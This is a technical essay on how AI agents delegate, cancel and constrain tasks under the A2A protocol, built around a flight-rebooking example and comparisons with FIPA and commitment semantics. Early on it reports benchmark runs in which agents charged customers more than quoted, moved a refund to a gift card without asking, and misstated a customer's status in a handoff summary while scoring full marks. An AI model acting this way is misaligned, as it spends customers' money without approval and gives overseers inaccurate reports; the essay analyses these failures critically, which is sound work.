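| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and domain. In the shop domain, Mistral ranked above Kimi on the benchmark's own score but below it once the six checks were included.

These percentages cover more than breaches of a customer's limits. The score counts a misstated baggage rule as heavily as an unapproved charge, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. In the airline cases, failures to respect a customer's wishes or answer a question made up only 2 to 11 percent of the violations, depending on the model, and actions against the airline's policy made up 24 to 35 percent. Much of the rest were false statements about policy, prices or flights.

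The judge seems fairly reliable when it reports a violation. The researchers checked 150 randomly chosen assessments and agreed with 89 percent. They also read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed 94 to 95 percent for each model. This second review covered only runs the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5, the judge, also assessed its own runs. The benchmark has faults too. For example, its simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed a booking, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking.

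Some of the airline cases are much like the expensive ticket. Mistral told one customer that an upgrade would cost 69 dollars without looking up the new fare. The customer agreed, and the system charged 209 dollars. The final booking matched the expected one, and the agent received full marks. Another customer asked Kimi to put a refund on a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, so Kimi put the 414 dollars on a gift card without asking, and also received full marks. In A2A, both agents should have moved the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` when the facts stopped matching what the customer had agreed to.

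In a third case, GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member and found that her membership was "regular". It then passed her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. The run got full marks on the benchmark because the agent had made the lookup and hadn't changed the database. A colleague relying on that summary could have paid compensation the airline didn't owe.

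These experiments did not use A2A, and each had a single agent talking to a customer. But τ-bench's verdict is stronger than `COMPLETED` in one respect, because a separate program compares the outcome with an expected answer. A travel agent sets `COMPLETED` on its own work, and the assistant usually has only the employee's request to compare that work with.

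## Cancelling, revising and replacing a delegated task

The employee may change her mind while the travel agent is still working, perhaps because the meeting is off or has moved again. A2A's only operation for such cases is `CancelTask`, which asks the receiving agent to stop work on one task. It doesn't return a ticket the agent has already bought, and it can't change one limit while leaving the others in place.

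### The cancel request and its replies

According to Google Cloud, a cancel request contains the task's identifier, an optional routing string and optional custom metadata. It has no field for explaining why the task is being cancelled. The assistant could write "meeting called off" in the metadata, but the travel agent may not recognize that metadata key. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for cancelling tasks through one of Google's own services, requires an empty request body, so it leaves no room for metadata.

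To cancel a task, the assistant also needs its identifier. The sending call stays open by default, so the identifier may arrive too late. An assistant that may want to cancel should set `returnImmediately` or open a stream, where the task object arrives first. Closing the stream doesn't stop the work, because tasks run independently of any stream under the unversioned copy of Google's specification.

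The same copy describes cancellation as an attempt that may not succeed. The task may have ended already, or the agent may not support cancellation at that stage.

| Reply | What the assistant learns | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A task in the state `CANCELED` | The receiving agent has recorded the cancellation, and the task cannot resume | Whether the software behind it has stopped, and what it did before |
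| A task in another state, such as `WORKING` | The task has not ended | Whether the agent will stop before its next action |
| `TaskNotCancelableError` | The agent can't cancel the task in its present state | Which state that is, until the assistant fetches the task |
| `TaskNotFoundError` | The assistant can't reach a task with this identifier | Whether the agent has deleted it, the identifier is wrong or the assistant lacks access |
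| No reply | Nothing | Whether the request arrived |

The assistant can safely repeat a cancel request after a dropped connection, since the copy gives several cancel requests the same effect as one. The second reply may still be an error, because a cancelled task can't be cancelled again.

Products differ in how they report the result of a cancel request. If the task has already finished, the client described in Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* prints the task's final state unchanged instead of an error. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation of another toolkit, warns that a reply of "canceled" acknowledges the intention to cancel but doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped.

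The assistant can therefore assume that a task in `CANCELED` will never become `COMPLETED`, but not that the work has stopped. None of the nine states means "cancellation requested, work not yet stopped". Google Cloud's older reference tells clients to expect no more updates after a supported cancellation, so if a worker runs for another minute and buys the ticket, the assistant may not hear about it.

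*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to withdraw an agent's permissions, points out that cooperative cancellation in A2A and in MCP's tasks avoids promising an instant rollback, which is impossible once remote work has advanced.

### Four different wishes

Someone who says "cancel the trip" may want any of four things, and A2A has an operation for only one.

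| Wish | Example | What A2A provides |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the work | The assistant wants to try another travel company | `CancelTask`, for one task |
| Withdraw the goal | The meeting is off, so nobody needs the trip | No operation; the assistant can cancel each running task |
| Undo effects | The agent should return the ticket it bought | No operation; the assistant can ask in a message |
| Change one constraint | The meeting starts at 13:00, and everything else stands | No operation; the assistant can send another message to the running task |

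Withdrawing a goal is harder than stopping a task because several tasks may serve the same goal. The travel agent might be working on a flight, a hotel and a car. The assistant can ask it to list the running tasks in a conversation, then cancel them one by one. Ghumare notes that version 1.0 added this listing, and that before then a client that lost its task identifiers also lost the work. But the list covers only tasks at that agent, and finished bookings stay in place. In FIPA, an older standard for agent messages, an agent sent a cancel message to tell another that it no longer intended the action, which is closer to withdrawing a goal.

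To change one constraint, the assistant can send a message with the identifier of the running task. The copy of Google's specification lets clients refine a task this way, but agents can refuse such messages. The message has no field that identifies the instruction it replaces, but if the assistant writes "the meeting now starts at 13:00", a language model will probably understand that the fare limit still applies.

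Structured data makes this less certain. Suppose the assistant sends only `arriveBefore` with the new time. If the travel agent's software keeps the old values for the missing keys, the change works as intended. But if it treats the new data as the whole request, the fare limit and the hotel rule disappear. A2A doesn't specify which to do, so the two companies have to agree on a rule or the assistant has to resend everything.

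The message may also arrive while the travel agent is paying for a flight that lands at 13:30, which was early enough under the old instruction. A2A has no standard reply for confirming that the agent will apply the new limit before its next action. Cancelling the task and starting again avoids mixing two versions of the request, but the employee may lose a seat the agent was holding for her.

### A cancel request during the purchase

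Suppose that the travel agent finds a flight that lands at 11:40 and costs 470 dollars, which is 180 dollars more than the old ticket and so needs no approval. The agent then works through these steps (the times are invented):

| Time | What happens | State | If a cancel request arrives just afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent starts its search | `WORKING` | There is nothing to undo |
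| 10:04 | It holds a seat without paying | `WORKING` | The seat stays on hold until the agent releases it or the hold expires |
| 10:09 | It pays the difference, and the airline puts the old seat back on sale | `WORKING` | The employee has a ticket she may not need |
| 10:10 | It emails the new arrival time to the hotel | `WORKING` | The hotel has the email; the agent can only send a correction |
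| 10:12 | It attaches the ticket and ends the task | `COMPLETED` | The agent should reply with an error |

The task's state is the same before and after the payment. If the cancel request arrives at 10:11, the ticket already exists, but the agent can correctly set `CANCELED` because the task isn't complete. The agent hasn't attached the ticket yet, so the assistant may receive a cancelled task with no artifacts and conclude that nobody bought anything.

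The travel agent may not know what happened either. At 10:09 it sends the payment, and the connection to the airline breaks before the reply arrives. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that an error from a remote service doesn't by itself prove that the action had no effect. The agent has to ask the airline whether the ticket exists before it can tell the assistant what is left to undo. If it assumes that the payment failed and tries again, it may pay twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, lists duplicate side effects among their known failures, for instance when an agent repeats actions after a restart.

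### Compensation

Compensation is a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund after a purchase. The standard treatment comes from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. A job that lasts hours and involves several companies is hard to run as one transaction. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides the job into smaller transactions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, describes each transaction as having a single compensating operation that can undo its side effects.

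If a saga fails after its third step, the system compensates for the steps in reverse order. In the trip example, the agent would send the hotel a correction, return the ticket and then release the seat. The order matters because an airline is unlikely to release a seat while a paid ticket is still attached to it.

The result is rarely the same as if nothing had happened. The airline may keep a 90-dollar fee, another passenger may have bought the employee's old seat, and the hotel has still read the first email. *POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky tool calls, cites a stricter definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. The free hold meets that definition, but the purchase doesn't if the airline keeps a fee.

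Compensation also needs permission. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* describes it as a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. The employee allowed a fare increase of up to 200 dollars but did not mention cancellation fees, and the cancel request has no standard field for approving them. If the travel agent returns the ticket at once, it spends 90 dollars that nobody approved, but if it waits for an answer, it may miss the refund deadline. The assistant could avoid this problem by stating in the original request what the travel agent should do with holds and tickets after a cancellation.

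*POLAR* describes SagaLLM, a 2025 agent system by Chang and Geng that generates compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, such a system has to find the compensating operation for each tool call and the inputs that operation needs. To return a ticket, for example, the agent needs the ticket number from the purchase.

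*POLAR* objects that SagaLLM and similar systems don't show the recovery path in advance, so people can audit a rollback only after it has run. Delegation through A2A makes this harder because the travel agent's tools are hidden, so the assistant can't call the refund tool itself, and the task object has no field that lists the agent's outside actions or the ways to offset them. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every side effect to the records that justified it, so that someone who later finds a bad record can trace the payments and messages it led to.

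Support for undoing work seems uncommon in the research. The survey found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. Many of those publications may have had no reason to include one, so the count doesn't show how many commercial agents can refund a ticket. Still, the assistant shouldn't assume that the travel company's agent can refund one.

### Following up on a finished task

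A task in a final state can't restart, so a refund or a correction needs a new request. *Life of a Task* explains that this rule lets clients refer to a finished task knowing that its state, messages and artifacts won't change. It also ties each artifact to one unit of work and means developers never have to choose between reopening an old task and creating a new one.

The new request can link to the old task by sharing its `contextId` or by listing its ID in `referenceTaskIds`. The message format in Google Cloud's older reference has only `contextId`.

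In an example from *Life of a Task*, a client books a flight to Helsinki, then requests a hotel and a snowmobile ride as two parallel tasks based on the flight task. When the hotel task finishes, the client requests a spa visit at the hotel in a fourth task, while the snowmobile task is still running. All four tasks share a context. If the traveller calls off the trip at this point, the client can cancel the snowmobile and spa tasks, but it has to make new requests to get refunds for the flight and hotel.

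Neither link describes how the tasks are related. A request for a hotel "based on" the flight and a request to refund the flight would both list the flight's task identifier, so only the wording of the message shows whether the new task depends on the earlier one or undoes it.

The constraints can reach the new task in three ways. The receiving agent may retain them from the shared context, it may read them in the earlier task's history, or the delegating agent may send them again. The copy of Google's specification recommends, but doesn't require, that agents use the shared context and the referenced tasks to understand a follow-up. It also allows agents to delete old contexts and only recommends that they document when they do so. The earlier task's history may also be incomplete, since the agent may not have stored the message with the fare limit.

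A limit can be ambiguous even if the agent remembers it perfectly. Suppose the assistant responds to the late 410-dollar ticket from `task-77` with only "find an earlier flight". The agent may remember that an increase of more than 200 dollars needs approval, but it could measure the increase from the original fare of 290 dollars or from the price of the ticket it is replacing. If it measures from the ticket's price, it could spend up to 610 dollars without asking, 320 dollars more than the original fare.

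It is safer to restate the limits in a form that doesn't depend on the earlier task:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-140",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "referenceTaskIds": ["task-77"],
    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "The flight in task-77 lands after the meeting starts. Replace it with one that lands before 14:00 on 12 November 2026. Get approval before changing the cabin or accepting a fare above 490 dollars. The hotel may know her arrival time but not the reason for the trip."
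      }
    ]
  }
}
```

An approval from the first task shouldn't automatically carry over to the second either. Ghumare reports a similar rule that an agent must not assume a credential it obtained during one interruption covers later messages, even on the same task.

The links are of little use if the assistant moves the work to a different company's agent. The new agent didn't create `task-77` and probably can't read it. It may also refuse the old context identifier, because agents can reject identifiers they didn't generate. The assistant has to send the entire request again, which is another reason to keep its own copy. The assistant should also find out what the first agent did before the second one buys anything, or the employee may end up with two tickets.

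### Work passed to a third agent

Suppose the travel agent has asked an airline's agent to make the purchase, which creates another task. If the assistant cancels its task with the travel agent, the cancellation reaches the airline's agent only if the travel agent sends its own cancel request.

A2A has no standard link between the two tasks. Google Cloud's reference lists six fields for a task, and none identifies a parent task. The reference uses "parent task" to mean the task that a notification setting belongs to. The travel agent could put the assistant's task identifier in `referenceTaskIds` when it contacts the airline, but the airline's agent may have no access to that task, and the field doesn't distinguish a parent from any other related task.

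Requests for a credential or a human approval can travel up such a chain in a more orderly way. Ghumare explains that the agent that needs one can move its task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`, and the agent that delegated the work can put its own task into the same state and pass the request up. The specification's description of the cancel operation has no matching rule for passing a cancellation down. The travel agent may set its task to `CANCELED` without ever contacting the airline, and the assistant would get the same reply as if the whole chain had stopped.

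A draft for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, is stricter. An implementation that supports cancellation must cancel the request and "all nested activities related to that request". Supporting cancellation is optional, because some programs can't react to a cancellation while they are working.

Stopping everything below a cancelled task can also be wrong. The airline's agent may be holding two seats together for the employee and a colleague who is still travelling. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* lets such shared work continue if another valid request supports it. The paper treats a final state as evidence about the registered task alone. Its proposed protocol must also handle permissions derived from the original one, obligations that providers have already accepted, and messages still in transit.

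*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for multi-agent systems, describes how to withdraw delegated authority. A central control system marks all delegations below the withdrawn one as invalid and notifies the running agents. They stop new work, cancel or contain actions in progress and report any agents further down that they can't reach. The audit record includes the delay and the actions that agents completed before the notice arrived, and a person steps in if the process takes longer than the declared limit. This procedure would give the employee a much better account of her trip than `CANCELED` does. But it requires a control system that all the agents obey, and the assistant, the travel company and the airline have no reason to share one.

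Developers can add the missing link through A2A's extensions. The MOSAICO project has made a "super-task" extension, whose name suggests a larger task that contains others. *Document A2A super-task extension*, an entry in the project's issue tracker, is a request to document each extension's identifying address, the metadata it adds to messages and its intended meaning, so that the project's partners can understand it. For cancellation, the intended meaning matters most, because a link alone would only let an operator trace the airline's task back to the employee's trip. For the operator to stop the purchase, the extension would also have to define whether cancelling the larger task obliges each agent to cancel the smaller ones, and what an agent must report if it has already bought the ticket.

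## How earlier agent languages wrote goals into messages

A2A has no rule for passing a cancellation down a chain of agents, but *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) required a machine that received a termination message to stop the job and all its unfinished subcontracts. Over the next two decades, researchers designed languages in which every message carries a label for what the sender is doing, such as asking, agreeing or refusing. A2A kept little of this work, and the older languages' problems partly explain why.

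### The Contract Net Protocol

Reid Smith worked at a Canadian defence laboratory. His main example was a simulated network of sensors and computers that mapped vehicle traffic over a large area. A machine with a job to hand out is that job's manager, and the machine that takes it is the contractor. A machine can be both, because a contractor may split its job and hand out the pieces.

The manager starts with a task announcement, which has four main slots. In Smith's example, machine 25 announces a signal-collection job. Only machines in area A with a sensor may bid, and each bid must give the bidder's position and list its sensors. Machine 42 lists three sensors in its bid, and the award specifies which two it must use.

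The travel request could go into the same slots if the assistant were choosing among several travel companies:

| Message | Slot | Purpose of the slot | In the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Task abstraction | Describes the job briefly, so that machines can rank it against others | Rebook a flight to Chicago on 12 November |
| Announcement | Eligibility specification | Lists what a bidder must have | Access to the airline's ticketing system |
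| Announcement | Bid specification | Sets out what a bid should contain | Arrival time, cabin and fare |
| Announcement | Expiration time | Closes the bidding | 09:00 on 5 November |
| Bid | Node abstraction | Describes the bidder's relevant capabilities | Arrival at 11:40, economy, 470 dollars |
| Award | Task specification | Gives the contractor the data it needs to start | Booking QX7R2, arrival before 14:00, the approval rules and the hotel rule |

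The announcement has no slot reserved for constraints on the work. The eligibility specification limits who may bid, and the expiration time is unrelated to when the employee must arrive. Her limits go in the award's task specification, which is almost as open as A2A's content parts. Smith acknowledged that the protocol fixes the type of information for each slot but leaves filling the slots for a particular kind of work as "the difficult task of the user".

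The bidding would still have helped the employee, because the assistant would see the arrival time and the fare before anyone bought a ticket. It could reject the flight that lands at 14:25 and ask for approval of the 630-dollar fare. This goes slightly beyond Smith's design, in which bids describe what a machine can do rather than offer a price. The assistant could also leave the hotel rule out of an announcement that goes to many companies and send it only to the winning bidder.

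Bids are binding, so a machine that wins several awards must queue them and work through them in order. Smith accepted that this might slow the system, because letting machines refuse would have required extra messages. A manager that already knows which machine it wants can skip the bidding and send a directed award, which the recipient may refuse with a reason. If a contractor fails, the manager announces the job again. The protocol doesn't penalize the contractor. That made sense when all the machines belonged to one cooperative system, but it would be a poor basis for dealings between a traveller and an airline.

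The machines also share a small language with a few general terms, such as `TASK` and `TYPE`, and the developer adds terms such as `SENSOR`. A machine can request the procedures for handling an unfamiliar type of task. Smith tested this in simulation and called his choices about bidding tentative.

### Messages as actions

By the 1990s, researchers wanted agents from different developers to understand one another, so they borrowed speech act theory from the philosophy of language. The theory treats speaking as a kind of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a football match, where a referee who calls "foul" makes it a foul, while a player who shouts the same word changes nothing. The theory also separates the content of a message from the act the speaker performs with it. For example, "The flight lands before 14:00"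 could be a report, a promise or a condition of sale.

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) implemented this distinction in software. According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025), each KQML message has a label for the act, such as `ask-if`, `tell` or `reply`, and separate slots for the content, its language and its vocabulary. But KQML gave the labels no formal meaning, which the survey lists as one reason large deployments did not appear.

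The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, tried to supply that meaning. FIPA (2002), in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, defines 22 acts, each with a description in English and a formula in logic. The assistant's request, with an invented vocabulary, might look like this:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name assistant)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name travel-agent))
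  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name travel-agent)
      (rebook QX7R2 (arrive-before 12-nov-2026 1400))))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology business-travel)
```

The first word is the act. The content is written in SL, a formal language identified by the `:language` parameter, so a program can tell that `rebook` is an action for the travel agent to perform. The `:ontology` parameter names a shared vocabulary with defined terms. The `business-travel` vocabulary, for instance, would have to specify whether "arrive" means landing at the airport or reaching the meeting. FIPA considers a message incomplete if it lacks these two parameters and the agents have no other arrangement, because nothing then gives its content a meaning.

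Five of the acts cover most of what happens to a delegated task:

| Act | What the sender expresses | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | It wants the receiver to perform an action | That the receiver will perform it |
| `agree` | It intends to perform the action once a stated condition holds | That it owes the action to anyone |
| `refuse` | The action isn't feasible and hasn't happened, for a stated reason | That the receiver will understand the reason |
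| `inform` | It believes a statement and wants the receiver to believe it | That the statement is true |
| `cancel` | It no longer intends the receiver to perform the action | That the receiver should stop |

In FIPA's example of a refusal, an agent declines to reserve a flight from London to Munich because the customer's account has insufficient funds. The FIPA message has a separate place for the reason, whereas an A2A agent that sets `REJECTED` can give its reason only in the text of a status message.

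To stop the work, the assistant must send the travel agent a new `request` to stop, and the standard allows the travel agent to ignore that request too.

### What a request formally means

FIPA defines each act by the mental states of the agents, and the definition of a request is short:

```
<i, request (j, a)>
  FP: FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
  RE: Done(a)
```

Here `i` is the sender, `j` the receiver and `a` the action. `B` stands for belief and `I` for intention. The `FP` line gives the conditions for making the request. Any preconditions of the action that concern the sender's state of mind must hold. The sender must also believe that the receiver is the one to perform the action, and must not already believe that the receiver intends to perform it. The `RE` line gives the result an agent would want from this act, which is that the action gets done.

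Under a general rule for receivers, the travel agent should believe, on seeing the request, that the assistant intends the rebooking to happen. The definition doesn't require the travel agent to form any intention of its own. In FIPA's example, Harry asks Sally whether it is raining. He can expect her to understand that he wants to know, but he can't assume she will answer, because she may be busy.

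The standard gives two versions of this definition. The one above comes from the entry for `request`. The version in the annex on formal meaning has a stronger last condition, which requires the sender to positively believe that the receiver does not have the action as a goal. If the assistant doesn't know whether the travel agent is already rebooking the trip, it may send the request only under the first version.

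### Singh's objection

In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside an agent can verify what it believes or intends. Suppose the travel agent informs the assistant that no flight below 490 dollars lands before 14:00. The standard requires the travel agent to believe this. If it never searched, it has broken the standard, but the assistant can't tell that from the message. Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that defining messages by agents' mental states doesn't suit most systems of independent agents, because there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs of agents built by different people.

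Reading the travel agent's code might not show whether it has the beliefs that FIPA's formal model requires. FIPA allows an agent's goals to be implicit in the assumptions of a simple program instead of stored as explicit items. This gives developers freedom in how they build agents, but it also lets them describe almost any program as having the right beliefs. In its 2002 standard, FIPA acknowledges that it has not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to the model.

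Singh's second complaint was that the conditions rule out ordinary business exchanges. An agent may `inform` another of something only if it doesn't think the other already has a view on it. But people often repeat the agreed price at the end of a negotiation to make it final. A travel agent would break the rule by writing "so the fare is 470 dollars" to an assistant that already knew the fare.

These objections count against using models of an agent's beliefs and intentions to decide who has broken a rule. Such models are still useful to a developer, because an assistant needs some model of what the travel agent probably knows to decide what to tell it.

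### Public commitments

The alternative defines a message by the obligation it creates. Everybody who sees an agent make a promise can know that it made one, whatever it privately intends. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) gives the usual form:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition holds. Suppose the travel agent replies to the request with an offer. If the assistant accepts a fare of 470 dollars by noon on 5 November, the travel agent will issue, by 18:00 that day, an economy ticket for the flight that lands at 11:40. The travel agent is the debtor, the assistant is the creditor, accepting the fare is the condition, and the ticket is the result.

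| Stage | What happens on 5 November | What the travel agent owes |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | At 09:30 the travel agent makes the offer | The ticket, if the assistant accepts by noon |
| Condition met | At 10:30 the assistant accepts the fare | The ticket, by 18:00 |
| Fulfilment | At 15:00 the travel agent issues the ticket it described | Nothing more |
| Release | At 13:00, with no ticket issued yet, the assistant writes that the meeting is off and the ticket is no longer needed | Nothing more |
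| Violation | At 18:00 there is no ticket, or only one that lands at 14:25 | It has broken the commitment |

The last three rows are alternatives. Someone with the messages and the ticket can tell which one happened without knowing anything about the travel agent's software. The state `COMPLETED` would not be enough, because it shows only that the travel agent's work ended, and the agent promised a particular ticket. *A mechanism for discovering semantic relationships among agent communication protocols* (2024) describes commitments as facts that messages create and later events end, so a program can keep a list of those still open.

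The power to release a debtor from a promise belongs to the creditor, since a debtor that could release itself would have promised nothing. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents in group chats, where several people may comment on one promise. Under this rule, a second-hand report of a release doesn't release the debtor. If the hotel's agent writes that the traveller has called off her trip, the message is only evidence of what she did, and the travel agent should ask the assistant, its creditor, before dropping the booking. Similarly, once the assistant has released the travel agent, a colleague's "go ahead with it after all" restores the promise only if the colleague also had the power to release the travel agent.

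The trip is a harder case because the employee wants the ticket but the assistant made the deal. If she is the creditor, a release from the assistant is valid only if the assistant has authority to speak for her. The travel agent can't see that authority, just as it can't see an approval.

Commitments also work less well for the hotel rule. The travel agent can promise not to reveal the reason for the trip, but a breach would happen in an email that the assistant never sees. If the disclosure came to light, the commitment would still establish that it was a breach. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection* proposes watching the debtor's actions for signs that it has stopped working towards the result, so that problems are noticed earlier, but under A2A the travel agent's actions are mostly hidden.

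### How A2A compares

| | Is the kind of act explicit? | Does the content have shared meaning? | Does acceptance create an obligation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract Net | Yes, each message has a type | Yes, within one system, once a developer adds the terms | Yes, a bid commits the bidder |
| FIPA | Yes, 22 acts | Only if both agents know the language and vocabulary | No, `agree` reports an intention |
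| Commitments | Yes, to the extent that it creates, changes or ends an obligation | Only if both agents define the condition and result alike | Yes |
| A2A | Partly | Not beyond the format | No |

"Partly" is the right answer for A2A because the protocol has a separate operation for cancelling, and its states `REJECTED` and `INPUT_REQUIRED` distinguish a refusal from a question. But the assistant sends its first request, its later correction and its approval of a fare as ordinary messages with the same role, so only the wording distinguishes them.

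*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that A2A, like FIPA's earlier language, standardises the message envelope but doesn't manage the meaning of the contents. This is a little unfair to FIPA, whose language at least let the sender name the vocabulary being used, although naming a vocabulary doesn't prove that the receiver interprets it in the same way.

FIPA has a "no" in the last column because the intention behind an `agree` binds the travel agent to its own goal, not to the assistant. FIPA's logic defines an intention as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. The English description of another act, `request-when`, comes closer to a promise. An agent that receives one should either refuse or take on a commitment that lasts until the agent has carried it out, the requester cancels, or the agent can no longer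 honour it and sends a refusal.

In A2A, an agent that has acknowledged a task may still reject it. The Agentic AI Foundation lists four things the protocol standardises (the Agent Card, the task, the message and the artifact), and none is a promise. The travel company may well owe the employee a ticket under its terms of sale, but neither agent can read that obligation from the task object.

### The case for leaving the content informal

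Formal content requires somebody to reconcile the programs' vocabularies before the first message. For example, if the travel company's vocabulary defines "fare" without taxes and the assistant's includes them, the two programs would compare different numbers with the same limit, so a person has to notice the difference and write a conversion. Ten companies with ten vocabularies need up to 45 such conversions, one for each pair, unless they all adopt a single vocabulary and keep it up to date.

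FIPA's users met this problem in practice. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes the Agentcities experiment, in which agents that followed the standard still needed agreements outside it before they could work together. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* says FIPA's language was confined to academic and defence uses because ontologies were complex to manage and its XML encodings were wordy, though FIPA's own examples use a fairly compact bracketed notation.

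A related project, the Semantic Web, tried to describe the contents of ordinary web pages in shared formal vocabularies. It too fell far short of its aims. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* attributes this mainly to incentives, since maintaining the descriptions was expensive and nobody had a business reason to pay for it. Smaller vocabularies did better. By 2016, more than 31 percent of web pages carried annotations from one of them, Schema.org.

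Formal content alone may not explain why FIPA failed on the open Web. The same survey attributes much of the failure to FIPA's architecture, which relied on long stateful conversations, while the Web favoured simple, independent requests. A lighter protocol with the same vocabularies might have spread further, though the work of agreeing on terms would have remained.

Language models can read a request that nobody has formalised. If the employee adds that she can't manage stairs after an operation, the assistant can pass this on, and the travel agent can look for a connection with lifts. A FIPA agent would have needed a term for that constraint in advance. Because people's requests vary so much, this is a large advantage, and companies probably won't give it up.

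Agents that rely on prompts are less predictable than agents that exchange labelled acts. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) observes that a labelled act made the intent of a message explicit, whereas the implicit guidance of a prompt now shapes how an agent interprets a message and how willing it is to cooperate. Two travel agents with different prompts could read "get approval for more than 200 dollars" differently without either breaking a rule of the protocol.

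The work that vocabularies require is a reason to avoid formal content, but only a weak reason to avoid labelling the act or recording who owes what. FIPA kept these separate. It allows the content of a request to be in any language the receiver understands, and one of its examples is a line of Visual Basic. In the 1990s this could hardly include the employee's own English, but now it can. An A2A message could carry her words unchanged under a label such as "request", and a later one could carry "yes, up to 340 dollars" under the label "approval". A program could use the label to find the approval in a long history, but not to check who authorised it.

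## Recent designs that give goals and constraints their own fields

Two companies that want a label for approvals or a field for the fare limit can write an A2A extension instead of waiting for a new version of the protocol. An extension is a published set of rules for extra data that both agents agree to use. In other designs, the tool's author, the payments industry or the delegating agent chooses the fields. This choice matters because a program can read a limit directly only if the limit has its own field.

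### Extensions in A2A

According to A2A's *Extensions*, an official guide from before version 1.0, anyone can define and publish an extension. An extension can add information to the Agent Card, add operations to the protocol, or restrict what messages may contain. The guide's example is a healthcare extension that requires agents to encrypt patient information and send it in a standard medical format. A travel extension could likewise require an arrival time, a fare rule and a list of facts to keep from the hotel.

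An extension can't add a field to A2A's own objects, so a deadline still has to go in the metadata. It also can't add a value to A2A's fixed lists, such as a state called "waiting for fare approval". The travel agent would use the existing state `INPUT_REQUIRED` and record in the metadata what kind of question it is asking. Software that doesn't support the extension still receives a valid state and misses only the kind of question.

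AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, explains that extension data goes in the metadata under the extension's identifier. With an invented extension, the employee's request might look like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-150",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "extensions": ["urn:example:travel-limits:v1"],
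    "parts": [
      { "text": "Please rebook trip QX7R2 so that she arrives before her meeting." }
    ],
    "metadata": {
      "urn:example:travel-limits:v1": {
        "arriveBefore": "2026-11-12T14:00:00-06:00",
        "approvalNeeded": {
          "cabinChange": true,
          "fareIncreaseAboveUsd": 200
        },
        "hotelMustNotKnow": ["purpose"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The keys are the same ones the assistant made up earlier, but now a specification can define them. It can specify whether "arrive" means landing or reaching the meeting, and whether the fare increase is measured from the price of the original ticket. It can also make `fareIncreaseAboveUsd` a required number, so that the travel agent's software rejects the text "two hundred".

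Extensions are inactive by default. To use one, the assistant has to name it in `A2A-Extensions`, a setting that accompanies the request outside the message. What happens next depends on the travel agent's card:

| The travel agent's card lists | The assistant sends | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The extension, as required | A request without it | The travel agent rejects the request |
| The extension, as optional | A request without it | The agents use ordinary A2A |
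| The extension, either way | A request that activates it but breaks its rules | The travel agent rejects the request as invalid |
| Only version 1 of the extension | A request for version 2 | The travel agent ignores the activation and must not substitute version 1 |
| No such extension | A request that activates it | The travel agent can ignore the activation and do the job anyway |

Only the receiving agent can mark an extension as required. pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), the documentation for A2A's Go toolkit, includes a standard error for a client that doesn't support a required extension. The client has no equivalent, because a message lists its extensions as plain identifiers, with no way to mark that the agent should refuse the job if it doesn't know one of them. Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *A2A Extensions*, say that extensions let clients add requirements that remote agents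 "should support", but a travel company that doesn't know the travel extension may accept the job and ignore the fare limit.

The assistant may find this out too late. Aion, a software vendor, tells developers that an agent's response should list the extensions it activated. But because the sending call stays open by default, the list may arrive after the ticket has been bought. The assistant should read the Agent Card before it sends anything. It could also request only a search at first, and allow a purchase once a response confirms that the extension is active.

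An active extension can still contain false data. The guide tells developers to treat extension data from outside as untrusted input, and forbids extensions that bypass an agent's main security controls. If a message has the typed value `"approvedBy": "manager"`, the travel agent can find the approval but still has to verify it.

AGNTCY points out that a separate part of the Agent Card can list the permissions each skill needs. This could crudely enforce one of the employee's limits. If the travel company made searching and buying two skills with different permissions, the assistant could withhold permission to buy until the employee had seen the fare. The receiving agent would still have to recognise which skill a message calls for, and permission to buy would apply whether the fare had risen by 120 dollars or 340.

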